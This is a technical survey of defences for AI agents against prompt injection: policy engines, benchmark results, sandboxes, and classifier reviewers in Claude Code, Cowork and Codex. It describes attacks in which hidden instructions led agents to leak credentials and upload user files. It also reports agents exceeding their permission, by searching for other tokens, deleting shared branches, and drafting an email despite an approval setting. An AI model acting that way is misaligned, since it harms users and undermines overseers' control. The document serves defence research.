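The caller is both the agent and the person it works for. The target is what the call would change, the arguments are the details of the call, and the history is a record of what the agent has already done. If the engine returns "ask", it holds the call until a person decides.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds for its northern region. The agent may refund up to €200 a day in total, and only on orders from its own region. A developer could write the rule like this:

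```
if action is not "refund":                              deny
if target.region is not caller.region:                  deny
if arguments.amount is not more than 0:                 deny
if history.refunded_today + arguments.amount > 200:     ask
otherwise:                                              allow
```

The agent makes three calls in one day:

| Order's region | Amount | Already refunded that day | Decision |
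|---|---|---|---|
| North | €80 | €0 | Allow |
| South | €80 | €80 | Deny |
| North | €150 | €80 | Ask, because the total would be €230 |

The engine has to look up the order's region in the shop's own records, because injected text could make the agent supply a false region that the rule allows. It also has to keep one running total of refunds across all of the agent's tasks. Wei and Xiong point out that a limit of B on each task allows up to nB over n tasks, so an attacker could split a large refund among several conversations. The engine cannot use this rule to determine whether a customer deserves the money, so an injected instruction to refund €80 to a northern customer who kept the goods would pass.

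*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype policy engine that runs outside the model and took under 10 milliseconds per decision in preliminary measurements. If the engine crashes, times out or finds no matching rule, it denies the call, whereas a failed hook in Azure SRE Agent lets the call proceed by default. The prototype can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on a company server but must then notify the head of information security, and the system raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline.

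### AgentDojo

Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that measures how well agents work while someone is trying to hijack them. The agent gets simulated tools in one of four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank, or a travel agency. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, and it pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, for a total of 949 combinations. In one Slack task, a user asks the agent to give Dora and Eve feedback on their websites, and one of the sites contains an instruction to send a malicious link to someone else.

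Researchers report how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve their goal).

AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wording, so a low success rate shows resistance only to that wording, not to an attacker who adapts. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks automatically. The fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. The generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% on the banking tasks, both higher than the fixed attack's success rate against the undefended model.

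### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, makes an agent commit to a plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. It uses two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that a privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of Monday's meeting notes, sent to Alice. The privileged model might write:

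```
notes   = find_file("Monday meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this text", notes)
send_email(to="alice@example.com", body=summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. If the notes contain an instruction to send everything to Bob as well, the quarantined model may follow it and write a strange summary. But the program contains only one email call, which goes to Alice, so the attacker can affect what Alice reads but cannot add a step.

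This separation is not enough if the program takes an important detail from the untrusted text. If the user had asked the agent to email everyone who attended, the addresses would come from the notes, where an attacker could have added one. CaMeL therefore also uses information-flow tracking. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and carries the label over to anything computed from it. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reproduce this behaviour in a small programming language. A quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address stays marked as untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy can check the labels and block the call if, for example, it would send private data to a recipient who has no right to read it.

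Labels can miss indirect influence. For example, a program might set `urgent` to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the notes contain a certain word. If the word is absent, the value never changes, so CaMeL's interpreter may still label it as trusted even though the notes determined it. Untrusted text can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies have no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, such as a requirement that every booking is eventually followed by a confirmation.

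Peters-Gill and colleagues, including one of CaMeL's original designers, tested CaMeL on five models in 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and added an orchestrator agent that receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. They set no policies on labels, so the test measured only the effect of separating planning from untrusted text.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
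|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. In the website task, the orchestrator copied text from the site into its instructions to the Slack agent. That agent's privileged model treats its instructions as trusted, so it added the attacker's message to its plan. The team changed the interpreter so that an agent can pass on such text only as data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planner. After this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

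On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models tested. Most failures happened because the planner committed to a program too early. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in that program, so it can't add a step partway through a task as an ordinary agent can. The planner also has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen, so CaMeL relies on documentation of every tool's output format.

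For GPT-5.5, CaMeL had a considerable downside and no measurable benefit against these attacks. It may still be useful for strong models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the zero result as proof of immunity, because participants in a large public red-teaming competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

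### Rules that tighten during a task

Progent, another system from 2025, lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the call. The engine blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an explanation, so the agent can try something else.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent works. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts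 Slack messages to that name. The agent then reads the recent mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

At this point the model that writes the policy may be fooled too, and propose a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent therefore compares every proposed policy with the current one. The change is a narrowing if the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow, and otherwise it is an expansion. Progent checks this with a solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind. It applies narrowings automatically but requires approval for expansions, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. This guarantee does not cover the initial policy, which could be too broad.

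Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. They report that task completion stayed close to the undefended level on both. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

In the main tests, the approver accepted every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver's verdicts blocked nothing, and the low attack rates came from GPT-4o writing sensible rules that ordinary code then enforced. The attack rate was 2.5% when the team froze the initial policy for the whole task, and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them took fairly little work, though the approver has to recognise a bad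 expansion.

Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs. If a user asks the agent to book a hotel, a planted review could lead it to choose the attacker's hotel, and the booking would satisfy every rule.

### The same engines on small models

Many developers run agents on small models that fit on their own machines. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL and Progent on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thirteen were small by current standards, with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. In each test, the same model worked as the agent and wrote the program or policy meant to restrain it. The table gives averages on AgentDojo, including for CapLite, the team's own engine. Tokens here are pieces of text, not credentials.

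| Engine | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Its policies were also often too strict, blocking between 25% and 77% of the changes that the agent attempted under attack, depending on the model. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest. Xu and colleagues explain that larger models follow injected instructions more often and that these models' policies do not make up for it.

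CaMeL was far more secure. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single model. But small models often failed to write a working program, and one failed in up to 68% of runs. When a weak model writes a bad policy in Progent, it can let an attacker in, whereas a bad program in CaMeL usually only means that the task isn't completed.

These results are compatible with Progent's own, since GPT-4o is much more capable than most of the models in this test. They show that strictly enforcing rules offers little protection if the rules are wrong.

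### Permissions over calendars and web pages

Progent attaches its rules to tools, so a developer who wants to protect a calendar needs a suitable rule for every tool that can reach it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead attaches permissions to the calendar itself. It organises resources into trees, much as a computer organises files into folders. A calendar might be divided into years, months and days. A permission combines a part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026, and permission for a month covers all its days.

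When an agent requests June's events, a function supplied by the calendar application translates the call into the permission it needs. The engine subtracts from it the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent asks for June and July but has permission only for June, July remains and the engine refuses the call.

The same permissions apply when an agent uses a website through a browser. A configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions, and AC4A covers any parts the agent has no permission to use before the agent sees the page. For example, if an agent may only read a calendar, AC4A covers the "Save" button.

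Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with an agent that booked a flight, using GPT-5.4-mini, Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The engine blocked the agent from reading July's calendar when it had permission only for June, and from adding an event when it had permission only to read. It also blocked access to the credit card, and blocked the booking until the user granted permission for that flight. The researchers triggered some of the forbidden requests themselves. They did not measure how often attacks succeeded or how often the agent completed its tasks, with or without AC4A, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would protect a real user or how often it would interfere with legitimate tasks.

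AC4A relies on each application to describe its own calls correctly. If a calendar's function describes a call as reading January when it reads until mid-February, the engine will allow too much. A redesign can break a website's configuration file. Parts of a page that no entry in the file covers stay visible, so a forgotten entry exposes information, which Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults were meant to avoid.

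AC4A could enforce the regional part of the shop's refund rule but not the daily sum, because it cannot yet compare amounts. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a checkout limited to purchases under $200. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so a user who lets an agent move one meeting may leave it able to delete another meeting on the same day.

### Who should write the rules

Researchers disagree about whether developers, users or models should write an agent's policy. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, argue that one policy cannot work for everybody. If a developer allowed an agent to send passport details only to recognised airlines, the rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency but still be too permissive for someone who never wants to share them.

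A review of 21 proposed systems that let policies differ between users classified them by how a user states a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. Twelve systems enforce policies deterministically, with either ordinary code or a person making the decision. Most of the others rely on a model's judgement, for example by asking a second model whether an action complies or by having a model write the enforcement code.

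Progent counts as deterministic because code checks each call, although a model writes the rules. AC4A does not, because the functions that applications supply might use AI. CaMeL is not among the 21 because it sets one policy for all users. The classification is useful, but Xu and colleagues' results show that deterministic enforcement alone is little evidence that a system is safe; where the rules came from matters equally.

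Users know best what they want, but frequent prompts make them careless. None of the 21 systems combined low user effort with formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either asked for approval often or left the decision to a model that the user could barely control. When they set a tool to "Needs approval" in Claude's chatbot, Claude still created an email draft without asking. It said it had inferred permission from their request.

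A user's request can also be too vague to serve as a policy. *AutoDojo* reports that attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the action open, but only 13.9% of the time when it specified everything. An engine that derives its rules from an open request has the same problem, because the request doesn't establish in advance which actions the user would have wanted.

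Organisations can write rules in advance and apply them to every task. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced the attack success rate to zero, from 46.5% for an agent based on Google's Gemma model and 44.1% for one based on Meta's Llama. But the benchmark's measure missed some harm. Injected text still diverted payments to payees the user already knew, and in nine of the workspace cases the Llama agent carried out deletions that an attacker had ordered. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had mentioned. The written policy did not forbid this.

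Rules written in advance also go out of date, a problem Joshi and colleagues address with a hierarchy of categories. In their engine, a ban on reading protected health information automatically covers a new type of record once someone has classified it as a health record. An organisation can also state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, for instance when a project permits an export that the company generally forbids.

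Xu and colleagues' own engine, CapLite, works without anyone writing a policy for each task. It sorts tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions, so it treats a tool that sends or pays as one that makes changes. The model must list all its planned changes before it reads any untrusted text. The engine then allows a change only if its recipient, amount or other critical detail matches something the user wrote. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts. When the researchers removed the final check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, so the security did not come from the models.

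However, CapLite completed less than half as many harmless tasks as an undefended agent. Most of these failures came from poor planning by small models, but the rule itself can also interrupt harmless tasks. If a user asks the agent to pay "the landlord" and the account number appears only in an email, the engine has to prompt the user. The engine also does not restrict the text of a message, so an attacker could still influence what the agent tells a legitimate recipient.

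People and models together would probably write better policies than either would alone. People can write the few limits that should always hold, a model can narrow them for each task, and a person can decide on any change that would widen them. Progent already supports this by letting an organisation add fixed rules that the model's policy cannot override. These rules would limit the damage from a badly written task policy, provided someone had thought of the right limits.

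### Authorising effects

Permission to send mail does not specify which mail an agent may send, so Wei and Xiong propose defining authority by the effects an agent may cause. Progent can limit the permission to certain recipients, and AC4A can tie it to a resource, but both still depend on what a call appears to do. If the email tool's provider starts sending copies of every message to an analytics firm, the policy engine will make the same decision as before because the tool's name and arguments have not changed.

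Wei and Xiong propose that each service publish a signed "effect contract" describing everything a given call might do, including any effects on third parties. The user's grant lists the effects the task may have, and the engine compares it with the contract.

Suppose the grant lets the agent disclose an expense summary to Alice, and a receipt contains the words "also copy finance-bob". If the agent tries to email Bob, the engine refuses because the call's contract lists disclosure to Bob, which the grant does not include. But if the user had approved both Alice and Bob as recipients, the injected text could still make the agent choose Bob.

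Contracts have to be specific to be practical. If the email service's contract states only that sending mail may disclose data to anyone, the engine has to refuse even the message to Alice, because "anyone" goes beyond the grant.

Wei and Xiong prove a theorem about this arrangement. Let E(c) be the effects that call c really has, K(c) the effects its contract lists, and G the effects the user granted. The theorem has two conditions:

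1. Every contract is true, in the sense that it leaves nothing out: E(c) ⊆ K(c) for every call.
2. Every effect has to pass a checkpoint, which allows a call only if K(c) ⊆ G.

Therefore E(c) ⊆ K(c) ⊆ G, so nothing happens that the user did not authorise. The proof takes only two lines, but the conditions are difficult to meet. The second is Anderson's old requirement that the system must always invoke the check. The first is harder to meet because the engine usually cannot inspect another company's service. If a contract omits the copies sent to the analytics firm, the engine will approve the call without warning anyone.

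Wei and Xiong suggest making false contracts less likely by tying each contract to a specific version of the service, recording it in a public log and revoking it when someone discovers a violation. These measures help trace a false contract and limit how long it stays in use, but they cannot guarantee that a new contract is true. AC4A has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it relies on each application to report what its calls access.

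Wei and Xiong have not measured a deployment, but they propose several measurements, such as how much of its granted authority an agent uses, how long effects continue after a user revokes a grant, and how many approvals a person has to give per task. Until someone builds the system and collects these figures, it is unclear whether companies would write contracts precise enough to be useful or keep them accurate as their services change.

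## Sandboxes by default: Claude's products and OpenAI Codex

A sandbox limits the running program directly, so unlike a policy engine, it does not depend on accurate descriptions of tool calls. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox by default. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar sandbox, but by default it is off and a second model reviews risky commands instead.

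### What a sandbox shares with its host

A program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file or contact another machine. The main kinds of sandbox differ in what handles these calls and in how much of the host (the computer running the sandbox) the agent's code can still reach.

| Kind of isolation | What the agent's code has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
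| Process restrictions | Very little | The kernel, and the user's files and programs unless a rule excludes them |
| Container | Its own files, list of running programs and usually network connection | The kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The same, plus a substitute for most of the kernel | A small part of the kernel |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system, including the kernel | The hardware |

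Process restrictions are rules that the host's kernel applies to a program and everything it starts. macOS has Apple's Seatbelt built in for this, and Linux users can install bubblewrap. With these restrictions, the agent's commands start quickly and can use the developer's own tools, but they can also read any file the rules don't hide.

A program in a container has a separate set of files, but it still makes system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could expose the host. gVisor, a program from Google, reduces this risk by handling most of the container's system calls itself. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor divides the hardware between the virtual machine and the host. Azure SRE Agent's microVM is a small virtual machine.

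OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers who build their own agents to use isolated machines like these, and to use separate machines for users whose data must be kept apart.

### Three products for three kinds of user

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) described a different sandbox for each of three products: claude.ai, the chat service, where Claude can write and run code; Claude Code, which works on software on a developer's computer; and Claude Cowork, which does general office work with a user's documents.

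| Product and sandbox | Can read | Can write | Can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, in a gVisor container | Files in the container | The same files, until the session ends | Connected services and any addresses the network setting allows |
| Claude Code, with process restrictions switched on | Nearly the whole computer | The project folder and a temporary folder | No address until someone approves it |
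| Cowork, in a virtual machine on the desktop | The folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder | The same, unless the user or an administrator limits it | Addresses on an approved list |

The claude.ai container runs on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic's main task was to protect those servers and isolate customers from one another. An agent in the container can't reach the user's computer, so it can do little harm there, but it also can't work directly on the files stored there.

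Claude Code needs those files. Anthropic first relied on the user's judgement. The agent could read freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. This was reasonable for developers, who can read shell commands and often install software from strangers anyway. Anthropic added the sandbox later, when it found that users were approving too much.

Cowork's users are less likely to understand a shell command that searches for files and deletes them, so their approval would provide little protection. Anthropic therefore chose a virtual machine with a fixed boundary. The user's stored credentials stay on the host, and the user can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion.

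Anthropic has since moved most of this work off the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, as of October 2026 new sessions run by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and the desktop virtual machine remains only for existing installations. The cloud sandbox holds tokens that expire within hours, and Anthropic destroys it when the session ends. The agent can open local files only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. This protects the user's computer better, but the documents the agent opens no longer stay on that computer.

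### Approving prompts without reading them

Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code. The more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one, and they approved about 93% of them. By August 2026 they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that they read plans but approve individual commands without checking them.

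Anthropic also tested this directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work might well be more careful. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

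If so, a sandbox that removes most prompts should make people better at judging the rest. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the Claude Code sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use in 2025, because commands inside it can run without approval. Anthropic has not published data on whether users read the remaining 16% more carefully.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance, and many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice permits almost anything. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which helps only if they notice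 a problem in time.

### A second model as the reviewer

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and in August made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in as of late October.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier does not review file reads or searches. It also skips edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control. It reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

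The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent therefore can't argue to the classifier for a bad action, and an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate check looks for such instructions in tool results and warns the agent about them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

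Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to guard against overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a sign-in error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. In another, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies.

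Anthropic published these results when it introduced auto mode:

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, or about 850 in 10,000, compared with 40 in 10,000 for the two stages together.

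In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The policy engines that derive their rules from a vague request have the same difficulty.

Newer figures are more favourable to auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

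Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked the classifier with artificial cases. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the dangerous actions in 128 scenarios that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. Many were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. The scenarios concentrate on this known weakness, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. The results suggest that auto mode is a poor safeguard where a project file controls a live system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

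### A harmful prompt from a trusted user

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but it included a step to read the employee's cloud login file and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the file's contents in 24 of those runs.

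These runs all used one prompt, so they show that this attack was reliable but are weak evidence of how often others would work. Defences that prioritise the user's instructions over other text can't help when the user supplies the attack. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped this attack, by keeping the login file out of reach and blocking the outgoing message.

Claude Code's sandbox does only the second of these by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, commands in the sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, and the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect. In manual mode, the sandbox requires the user's approval before a command contacts a new address, but someone who has just pasted in the attacker's prompt might approve that too.

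Users can close this gap by listing the credentials that commands must not read. They can also replace some credentials with placeholders, which work much like the handles in Azure SRE Agent but last for a whole session instead of a single call.

The exercise also created a new hazard when the researchers posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

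Other attacks took effect before the user had agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in how Claude Code started up. In the simplest case, a developer opened a downloaded project whose settings file contained an attacker's command, and Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits to read a project's settings until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

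### An approved address and the wrong account

Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's API, so its network rules allowed that address. An outside researcher reported that an attacker could exploit this with a file in the user's shared folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

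Anthropic now describes each entry on the allowlist as granting access to every function at that address, where it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. The network rules did not distinguish a request to the model from an upload to a stranger's account. Similarly, a developer who allows a package registry so that an agent can download libraries may also have allowed uploads to it.

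Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that inspects requests to its API and passes only those carrying the token issued for that session, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy runs in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not otherwise distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. In the newer cloud sessions, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that is outside the sandbox and that the agent cannot change.

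Anthropic could make this repair because it runs the API and issues the tokens. Customers who allow another company's service have fewer options. Claude Code's network proxy normally checks only the destination's name and does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot detect which account receives a file. In documentation from May 2026, Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. Organisations can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but someone then has to write rules for each service's functions.

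When Claude Code's auto mode and sandbox are both on, Claude lists the addresses each command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. An approved address is available only to that command, which limits how long it stays open. This is a form of non-persistent authority, but the command can still use everything at the address while it runs.

Anthropic itself had written the component that failed in Cowork. The hypervisor, gVisor and the Linux filter for system calls did not fail. Anthropic concludes that companies should be most suspicious of the components they write themselves, because attackers have been testing the standard tools for years.

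The developer Simon Willison has complained that sandbox products are rarely documented well enough to show how far anyone can trust them. In a short commentary on Anthropic's article *How we contain Claude across products*, published under the same title, Willison (2026) praised the article as an exception. The article's list of failures also helps readers judge how far to trust the sandboxes, but Anthropic built those sandboxes and lists only the failures it knows about.

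### What isolation costs

Cowork originally ran everything in the virtual machine, including the harness. If the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the harness onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. After this change, Claude can still talk to the user and work with files when the virtual machine is unavailable, but it cannot run commands.

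Anthropic says the move had minimal impact on security, because the code Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. But in the original design, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. The file tools now run on the host, where Cowork's permission checks, rather than the hypervisor, restrict them to the connected folders. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with programs on the host, such as databases. Administrators have to decide which of these servers to trust.

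Process restrictions also cause practical problems. Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs cannot connect through its proxy even when the user has approved the address. Some versions of Ubuntu Linux block bubblewrap until an administrator changes a setting. Each problem gives developers a reason to switch the sandbox off or exempt a tool from it.

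Isolation also hides the agent from a company's security staff. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. To such software running on the host, Cowork's virtual machine appears as a single program, and the software cannot inspect what happens inside. It cannot monitor the cloud sessions either, because they run on Anthropic's computers.

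Anthropic lets administrators export logs of Cowork's activity but acknowledges that reading them afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team combines logs with live monitoring for Codex. When the endpoint software reports something unusual, an AI system looks up the user's original request, the agent's tool calls and the approval decisions, then passes its analysis to a person. Ordinary endpoint software can report that a program started, and the agent's logs help explain why.

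### Codex's defaults

In Codex, the sandbox mode determines what a command can reach, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask. A developer can therefore turn off all prompts and still keep the sandbox.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three modes for Codex. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to change them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the default for most local work, it can edit files in the current project and run routine commands there. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the limits on file and network access.

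Codex turns off network access for commands by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it recommends workspace-write mode for folders under version control, where the user can undo bad edits, and read-only mode for others. Codex also protects a few folders inside the project, including those that hold git's records and Codex's own settings. Otherwise an agent could loosen its rules by editing a file it was allowed to change. Claude Code's sandbox protects its settings similarly.

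The default limits on reading are looser than those on writing. To make a password file unreadable, a developer has to add a rule, as in Claude Code.

Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in containers on OpenAI's servers in two phases. During setup, it can use the network and any secrets the developer has supplied, for example to download a private library. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, so an instruction hidden in the project's files can't make the agent reveal them. By default, the agent also starts work without internet access.

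The agent can still search the web from a local session, but by default its results come from an index maintained by OpenAI rather than from live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant text just before the agent reads it, though OpenAI warns that cached results are also untrusted.

The main defaults of the two coding agents, as their makers described them between June and October 2026, compare as follows:

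| Default | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Reviewer of risky actions | A classifier, on most plans | The user |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Network for sandboxed commands | No address until someone approves it | Off |

In Claude Code with its default settings, the classifier is the main protection against harmful commands, because any command it allows runs with the developer's full access. In Codex, the sandbox limits routine commands without review, so a mistake by the reviewer matters only for requests to go beyond the sandbox.

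OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode is Auto-review, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Auto-review does not widen the sandbox itself, according to OpenAI's documentation. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

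According to OpenAI figures reported in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026), the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. This implies that only about 8% of actions needed a review. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. Anthropic first reported a rate of 83%, but the companies used different test cases, so the two rates do not show which reviewer is better.

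In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare Claude's auto mode directly with OpenAI's Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference seems to come from the models. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore greatly reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, while auto mode had almost none left to prevent. The test excluded the protections in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

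### How users loosen the limits

Users have to choose Codex's riskier modes deliberately. According to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, the desktop app leaves both Auto-review and full access out of the menu until the user enables them in the settings. Enabling a mode only adds it to the menu.

If a developer turns on network access for Codex's commands but not the proxy that applies address rules, the commands can contact any machine on the internet. A newer system of named profiles, described as a beta in OpenAI's *Permissions*, lets a developer combine file and network rules for a particular kind of work. Profiles can't be used together with the older sandbox settings. If an older setting remains in any configuration file, Codex generally follows it and ignores the profile.

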